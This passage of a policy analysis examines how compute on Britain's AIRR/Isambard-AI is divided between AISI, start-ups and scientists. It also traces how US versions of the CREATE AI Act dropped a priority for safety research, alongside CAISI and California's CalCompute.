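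In that case, AISI's million hours displaced a million hours of projects that reviewers thought decent but not outstanding. Other users therefore lost less than an average figure, like the commissioned six-to-one return on public compute, would imply. If the top tier had requested 10 million hours, AISI would have displaced some of the best projects instead, and the draw would have determined which ones.

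This reasoning depends on reviewers being able to tell the tiers apart. Applicants who each review five proposals may not do this well, and if they don't, the middle-tier projects that miss out are nearly as good as the winners. Officials could compare the winners and losers of a middle-tier draw to test the start-up subsidy, and the same comparison would show roughly what other users lose when an hour of compute goes to AISI.

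### How large the claims are

With 5,448 chips, Isambard-AI could provide about 47.7 million GPU hours a year if every chip ran all the time. Repairs and gaps between jobs will reduce this somewhat.

| Claim on Isambard-AI | GPU hours | Share of a full year |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Gateway award | 10,000 | 0.02% |
| Largest Innovator award | 150,000 | 0.3% |
| Largest award to a Sovereign AI company | 1,000,000 | 2.1% |
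| Largest open access award | 1,400,000 | 2.9% |
| Whole open access call | 8,000,000 | 17% |

AISI is missing from the table because the government appears to have published no figure for its share. The Roadmap guarantees AISI access but does not specify hours, chips or a percentage. The trade body techUK welcomed the Roadmap but said the allocations for AISI and Sovereign AI needed more detail. The University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* confirms that AISI is using Isambard-AI to study the risks of advanced systems, but does not give the amount of compute.

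The effect on other users depends heavily on the missing number, AISI's share of the machine. At 2%, AISI would use about as much as one well-supported start-up, and few people would notice. A 10% share would be 4.8 million hours, which could otherwise cover more than three of the largest open access awards or 477 of the largest Gateway awards. At 30%, AISI would take nearly twice as much as the whole open access call offered to scientists.

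Publishing AISI's share of the compute would reveal little that is secret. An enemy who learns that AISI used 3 million GPU hours last year doesn't learn which model it tested or what it found. The government might reasonably keep the timing of a large test secret, but an annual total would show other users how much compute they were giving up.

### What the early evidence shows

The first official evaluation of AIRR appeared in November 2026. According to Salmon, London Economics found that 43 universities had run 414 projects and that capacity had met demand. The vast majority of users surveyed said the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access. On this evidence, AISI's priority disadvantaged other users very little in the early period.

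However, the number of projects shows little about how full the machines were. If all 414 had received 10,000 GPU hours, they would have used 4.1 million hours, less than a tenth of what Isambard-AI can provide in a year. Low demand may also have reflected the rules, since researchers can't show that they want a million hours if the only route open to them offers 10,000. The Roadmap described Britain's public research machines in general as routinely oversubscribed, with some researchers going elsewhere and others limiting their ambitions.

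London Economics' evaluation contract ended in March 2026, less than nine months after the full Isambard-AI launched. Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* reports that the government opened AIRR to start-ups on a larger scale that same month, with access worth around £20 million a year. The evaluation therefore mostly describes a new machine before one of the groups with the highest demand for compute arrived.

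Those users have asked for more compute than Isambard-AI can provide in a year. The fund first gave six start-ups access to AIRR, according to Policy Connect, and the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* gives the maximum as 1 million GPU hours for each successful company. If all six took the maximum, they would use about an eighth of Isambard-AI's annual capacity. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that the fund received over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million hours. Providing that many would take all of Isambard-AI's capacity for about 17 months.

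Officials will turn down many of these companies. But even if reviewers cut the requests by a third, as XSEDE's committee did on average, the remaining 45 million hours would use almost all of the machine's capacity for a year.

The number of hours the start-ups will receive is harder to work out. At £2 per GPU hour, £20 million buys 10 million hours, or 21% of Isambard-AI's annual GPU hours. The fund announced in June that it would double the amount, which would raise the share to 42%. At £4 per hour, both percentages would halve. At either price, the industry track is large enough to affect all other users. London Economics had already noticed that demand was beginning to look constrained by capacity, and linked this particularly to the Sovereign AI allocations.

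The clearest sign of scarcity on AIRR comes from the priority given to industry. AISI's track may have added to the scarcity, but nobody outside government can say by how much. A scientist who failed to get hours in autumn 2026 would be wrong to blame safety research without knowing AISI's share. They might do better to ask how many hours went to start-ups that could have rented chips.

### Estimates of national demand

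Technopolis' estimate of total British demand would suggest an even worse shortage. Salmon reports that Technopolis put current demand for AI compute at 33–40 billion Nvidia H100 GPU hours a year and predicted 1.1 trillion by 2031.

These figures look too large to describe chips working in Britain. Providing 33 billion hours a year would take about 3.8 million H100s running day and night. Each can draw 700 watts, so the chips alone would need around 2.6 gigawatts. The Roadmap's target of 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centres by 2030 was three times the 2025 capacity, which implies Britain had about 2 gigawatts that year. British users could be relying on data centres abroad, but that doesn't explain the finding that national programmes meet around 15% of demand. That share would be about 5 billion hours a year, more than 100 times what Isambard-AI can provide.

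A slip between millions and billions wouldn't explain it either. If the true total were 33–40 million hours, Isambard-AI could supply all of it with capacity left over, and the total would be less than the 67 million hours that start-ups alone had requested. The 15% may instead be a share of users or of their workloads. Technopolis and London Economics' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, the survey behind the work, asked different groups about their current and expected use, and the answers may have mixed compute that people use with compute they would like.

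The survey helps show who depends on the machines, but its totals shouldn't be used to judge how scarce hours on AIRR are. National facilities account for just under a third of academics' use of compute. An academic who loses time on them may well have to wait or give up, whereas a company can often rent chips from a commercial cloud. Technopolis also found that references to AI were growing fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200% over five years. A linguist or historian new to AI probably has fewer alternatives than a computer scientist.

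### When priority displaces other work

AISI's priority takes nothing from other users while AIRR has spare hours, as it seems to have had for much of its early life, even if AISI's dedicated track sits partly idle. Once the machine is full, each hour for AISI leaves one less for other users. The loss is smallest when AISI returns the hours it doesn't need and the displaced projects are ones that reviewers rated lower. It grows if the top tier is already short of hours, or if idle chips stay reserved for AISI. Whether safety research is worth that loss depends on what AISI learns and what the other projects would have found, and the evaluation's headline findings on use, innovation and skills do little to settle that question.

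Priority can also delay users even if they eventually get all their hours. A project that spreads 1.4 million GPU hours over six months uses about 320 GPUs continuously. If officials pause it for two weeks to make room for urgent work, they postpone about 107,000 of those hours. A team that can save its progress and extend its schedule loses little, but one whose only engineer leaves at the end of the six months may lose its last experiment.

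Expanding AIRR will make room for more users, but it won't settle how much computing power AISI should have. The Roadmap plans to increase AIRR's capacity from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030, where one exaFLOP is a quintillion calculations a second. It doesn't specify whether AISI is guaranteed a proportion of that capacity or a fixed amount. Suppose AISI now has a tenth. Keeping that proportion would give it 42 exaFLOPS, twice the capacity of the whole programme in 2025, while keeping the same amount would reduce its share to half a per cent.

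Some of the new capacity will be rented. The UK government added a cloud access call to AIRR's page in July 2026, and in the Roadmap it expects commercial clouds to handle sudden peaks in demand and run finished models. This could suit safety testing well, because a researcher who puts thousands of questions to an open model doesn't need thousands of connected chips. If officials bought cloud hours for AISI's busiest weeks, nobody on Isambard-AI would have to stop work. Taxpayers would pay instead, and the government could compare the cost directly with the price of other research.

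Extending priority to independent safety researchers would take little compute compared with these other claims. Setting aside 1% of Isambard-AI's year would provide about 477,000 GPU hours, enough for nearly 12 projects the size of the first Gemma Scope. That is less than half of what one Sovereign AI company can receive. If the machine were full, the set-aside would still displace perhaps three or four middle-tier projects of the kind the Innovator route supported. If too few good safety proposals arrived, officials could release the hours to the next projects in the draw.

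## Does public compute win support without a safety priority? The United States

Britain gave its safety priority to one government body, while the United States offered one to any researcher in the country who applied to NAIRR's first call. It let that priority lapse in later calls, where safety was one focus among many. In June 2026, a House committee removed a similar priority from the bill that would put NAIRR into law. Support for the programme continued after both changes, although much of it has required very little from supporters.

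### The first call and its awards

The NAIRR Pilot's first call, in early 2024, put safety research ahead of other work, but more loosely than ranking priority would. Fit with the safety theme was one of six criteria, alongside readiness, feasibility, need for the compute, the team's experience and the size of the request. The call included no weights for these criteria. Every applicant was also asked to describe how their work contributed to the theme, so a team studying hospitals or bridges had a reason to look for a link to safety.

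The 35 winners included the projects on lakes, permafrost and crop pests, which had little to do with the theme. If officials had given compute to every acceptable safety proposal first, these three would have received only what was left. More than 115 proposals failed, so either few of those were good safety proposals or reviewers let other merits outweigh the theme. The projects also may not have been competing for the same chips. Applicants named a preferred machine and one alternative, so a lake project could get time on a machine that no safety researcher had requested. The theme didn't shut out other science, though it may have discouraged many scientists from applying.

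The number of safety projects among the 35 depends on the test used. Under a strict test, a project would count only if its results could help people detect or prevent harmful behaviour by AI systems, or explain how models work. Drexel's project on overseeing language models would pass, while Vanderbilt's on patient data and Virginia Tech's on reasoning would fail, although both fit the call's aims. A count based on those aims could therefore be much higher, and officials would have an obvious reason to prefer it.

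Someone could use the strict test on the published abstracts of the first 35 awards and of the hundreds that followed. Because the first group is so small, a modest fall in safety's share would be hard to distinguish from chance. A large fall could mean either that reviewers had changed their choices or that safety researchers had stopped applying. Officials would have to release the rejected proposals, or at least their topics, to show which had happened.

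### Three versions of the CREATE AI Act

According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*, lawmakers first introduced the CREATE AI Act in July 2023. No version has become law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced it in March 2025. Their version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025*, contained the set-aside and the ranking priority for safety and related topics.

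Four senators introduced a shorter bill, the *CREATE AI Act* (2026), in April 2026. Two months later, the House Science Committee replaced the whole text of its own bill with the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026).

| Provision | House bill, March 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 | House substitute, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes of NAIRR | Innovation, access, research capacity, testing of AI systems | AI research, workforce skills | AI research, workforce skills, research capacity |
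| Share of compute for safety and related topics | "Significant percentage" | None | None |
| Preference for those topics when compute is short | Yes | No | No |
| Safety training for new users | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safety checks on users' projects | Review of applications, audits of research | No | No |
| Safety checks on what NAIRR offers users | Audits | No | Policies and review |
| Testbeds, where researchers can test AI systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |

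The House substitute would still require new users to learn about safety and trustworthiness, and the NSF to review NAIRR's own resources, such as datasets and models, for safety problems. But it would not require anyone to review applications or audit research on safety grounds. For instance, officials might check a set of medical records before offering it to users but not look at the model that a user trained on it.

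The substitute requires the NSF to carry out the remaining safety review "pursuant to section 5603", but that section covers eligibility, open-source software, fees and research security, and has no rules about safety or ethics. The drafters may have cut such rules late and missed the cross-reference. If Congress passed the text as written, the NSF would have to decide for itself what a safety review involves.

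The 2025 bill also called for an interface with "structured access" to AI models, which might have developed into something like the platform that Heim and Anderljung proposed for studying closed models. The substitute includes models in a general list of resources but doesn't mention an interface. Some safety researchers may miss the interface more than the lost percentage, because those who need to look inside a company's model would gain more from structured access than from a reserved share of older chips.

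The reserved share would probably have been small anyway. NAIRR projects received about 3.3 million hours, according to CSET's 2024 count. If "significant" had meant 20%, safety and the other favoured topics would have shared 660,000 hours. Those hours would cost about $1.2 million at the rental price of $1.85 an hour that Khandelwal and colleagues used, and less on the older chips that supplied most of NAIRR's time. A philanthropist could replace that fairly easily. The reserved share would be worth more if NAIRR were much larger, so safety advocates have reason to care about the clause even if it would have done little at first.

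### What the sponsors said

The word "safety" doesn't appear in the Senate bill. But *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), a press release from the office of its lead sponsor, Senator Todd Young, promised that the legislation would "focus on improving the safety, reliability, and trustworthiness of AI". *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation*, a release from the office of another sponsor, Senator Martin Heinrich, lists four goals for NAIRR, including trustworthy AI and the testing of AI systems, neither of which is in the bill. The testing goal matches the 2025 House bill almost word for word, so Heinrich's staff probably reused text from an earlier version.

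On the day the House committee approved his substitute, Obernolte similarly described NAIRR as a way for researchers to develop "safe and trustworthy AI", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). All these sponsors seem to think that talking about safety helps the bill, whether or not they see any need for a rule giving safety research priority.

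They also gave many other reasons. Obernolte feared that advanced research would happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. In Heinrich's release, Senator Mike Rounds mentioned universities in his state, South Dakota, and Senator Cory Booker said that high costs had sidelined researchers. These arguments are about access, much like those of the NAIRR Task Force. A legislator who finds them convincing doesn't particularly need a safety priority to support public compute.

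### The vote of 29 to 0

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved the substitute by 29 votes to none. Although the substitute removed a set-aside, a ranking rule and one of NAIRR's four purposes, the committee described it in its record of the meeting as making "conforming and technical changes". This was probably standard wording, since the committee used the same phrase for the substitutes to most of the other bills that day.

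Nobody tried to restore the priority. The full list of amendments in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* has only one other change to the CREATE AI Act, a proposal by Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, to require NAIRR's resources to be interoperable. Lofgren (2026), the committee's senior Democrat, said in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* that she looked forward to moving the programme beyond its pilot phase. She didn't mention the lost clause.

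This is good evidence that the bill didn't need a safety priority to get through committee. Even if 14 of the 29 members had voted no because the clause was missing, the bill would still have passed with 15 votes. But we can't tell from the vote whether the clause would have gained or lost support. If five members had opposed the bill because it included the clause, it would still have advanced, 24 to 5.

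Committee approval is also an early step. LegiScan's *US HB2385* recorded no further action by September 2026, when it still listed 35 sponsors, 26 of them Democrats. Its latest listed text was the March 2025 version, which contained a priority clause that the committee had since dropped. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. AIP's *CREATE AI Act of 2026* (2026) listed no action on the Senate bill after its introduction.

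A full House vote might not settle the question either. According to Roll Call, Obernolte and a Democratic colleague, Lori Trahan, had drafted a broader package that would put NAIRR into law, override many state AI laws and set safety rules for the most advanced models. Some members might vote for it because of the safety rules and others because it overrides state laws. It would then be almost impossible to tell how many votes NAIRR had won on its own, or whether giving safety research priority would have made a difference.

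### Why the priority might have gone

No member appears to have given a public reason for dropping the clause, so any explanation has to come from the texts and their timing.

The change of administration is an obvious possible explanation. The pilot began under President Biden's executive order on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and its first call used the same phrase. President Trump revoked the order, although the NSF told FedScoop that the pilot was still running. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, the Republican chairman linked the committee's work to Trump's AI Action Plan and talked about innovation and competition from China. The administration had also cut research on some related subjects. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026) reports that in April 2025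 the NSF began ending grants that investigators considered too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. Some of these grants were for research on detecting deepfakes.

But the timing doesn't fit well. A Republican introduced the House bill, including the priority clause, two months after Trump took office. The committee also doesn't seem to have set out to remove language that Republicans associated with Biden, because its substitute adds civil rights and civil liberties to the training for new users and expands one of the 2025 bill's reviews of NAIRR's resources, which covered ethics and privacy, to include security, safety and civil rights. The substitute does drop the earlier bill's findings about diversity in AI research, so politics may explain some of the changes, but politics alone probably doesn't explain the removal of the priority clause.

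A more practical explanation is that NAIRR relies on compute that agencies and companies contribute for their own purposes, which makes a fixed share for safety harder to carry out. Suppose that donors decide how to use half of NAIRR's hours and none of them chooses safety. To give safety 20% of the total, officials would have to use 40% of the hours they control. A donor might also not want to support research that finds fault with its products. However, this reliance was not new in 2026. MeriTalk notes that the 2025 bill also relied on donations from agencies and industry, and its sponsors had still included the priority.

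General trimming fits the evidence better. The substitute also removes a special steering committee, detailed rules for data, and procedures for reporting misconduct, and it leaves far more to the NSF's judgement. Its first two purposes nearly match those of the Senate bill, which was released two months earlier without any safety provisions. The House drafters probably borrowed from the Senate text to make the two bills easier to reconcile, and the priority disappeared along with many other details. The priority's list of topics was so broad that few people had much reason to defend it.

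The committee may also have decided that safety belonged in a different bill. On the same day, it voted 29 to 0 to approve a bill that would put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into law. CAISI is part of the federal standards agency and was called the AI Safety Institute under Biden. Members added a duty to assess how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves and, at Foushee's request, research on interpretability. Foushee also proposed the only other change to the NAIRR bill, but she sought support for interpretability research in the CAISI bill instead.

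The CAISI bill could serve safety research better than a vague share of NAIRR. It would authorise $20 million a year through 2032. If the centre spent a quarter of that on rented chips at $1.85 an hour, it would get 2.7 million hours a year, about four times the 660,000 that a 20% set-aside might have provided. The money isn't certain, because an authorisation only permits Congress to spend it, and Congress had given CAISI no more than $10 million for 2026. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

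But a larger CAISI wouldn't necessarily help independent researchers. Its staff would choose the experiments, as AISI's staff do in Britain, and a professor who wanted to check the results would have to compete with everyone else for NAIRR time. The case for giving safety research priority relies partly on scrutiny by people who answer to neither the companies nor the government, and the committee's approach doesn't provide for that scrutiny.

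### Support that comes with money

None of the three versions of the CREATE AI Act authorises a sum of money, so members of Congress could support it without deciding what to give up for it. A bill authorising the Task Force's figure of $2.6 billion over six years would have led to harder bargaining. Some members might have demanded a safety priority in return for their votes, and others might have demanded chips for universities in their own states. A unanimous vote for a programme with no authorised sum is little evidence of how many members would have made either demand.

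The NSF's spending is more informative. The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive, but the agency is keeping NAIRR going with an operations centre, announced in September, that will get $7 million a year. University supercomputing centres in San Diego and Austin will run it, coordinate the organisations that supply NAIRR's resources, and train and support its users. The $7 million is under 2% of the roughly $430 million a year in the Task Force's plan, and it mostly pays for people to run the programme while other organisations supply the chips.

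A month earlier the NSF had announced a larger programme, worth $100 million, of regional computing hubs. Bennet (2026), in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*, reports that it will support 10 hubs at first. The NSF justified the programme as a way to speed up scientific discovery by giving researchers, students and teachers more compute. This is stronger evidence than the committee's vote that public compute can win support without a safety priority, because the NSF could have spent the money on something else.

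It is still evidence about what officials will support, and they may like the hubs because every region gets something. Safety research could still have been a better use of the same chips, despite the lack of political demand for it.

The Trump administration has supported some safety research. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 backed NAIRR and interpretability research in separate proposals, without giving interpretability priority access to NAIRR's compute. The AI Forge programme likewise directly supports work on a list of interpretability and control problems. Officials who wanted more of this research evidently preferred targeted funding to priority access.

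That preference makes some sense, because a direct grant avoids arguments over whether a study of lakes is in the public interest. But a small programme is easier to cancel than a rule in a permanent law. A later administration that lost interest in interpretability could let AI Forge lapse in a single budget. It would need Congress to repeal a set-aside, though it could interpret "significant percentage" so loosely that little of the set-aside remained.

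### California's CalCompute

California has kept safety among the aims of its own programme. SB 53, a 2025 law that also requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The law's aim is to advance AI that is safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable, partly by widening access to compute and supporting research that benefits the public.

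However, it doesn't give safety research any priority. A group of experts and public representatives is supposed to recommend how CalCompute should choose its users and projects, what it would cost and who should run it. They could propose a safety set-aside, or they could put small universities and start-ups first and still claim to follow the law. As with the Senate bill's press releases, mentioning safety was apparently useful or at least harmless, but legislators left the difficult decision about who gets priority to others.

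The law also delays planning until the legislature provides money. So California's legislators have approved a safety purpose without paying for a machine, while the NSF has paid for hubs justified by general science. If the experts recommend a safety priority, legislators will eventually have to vote on a budget for the cluster knowing who would get priority, and no committee in Congress has yet had to decide on cost and priority together.
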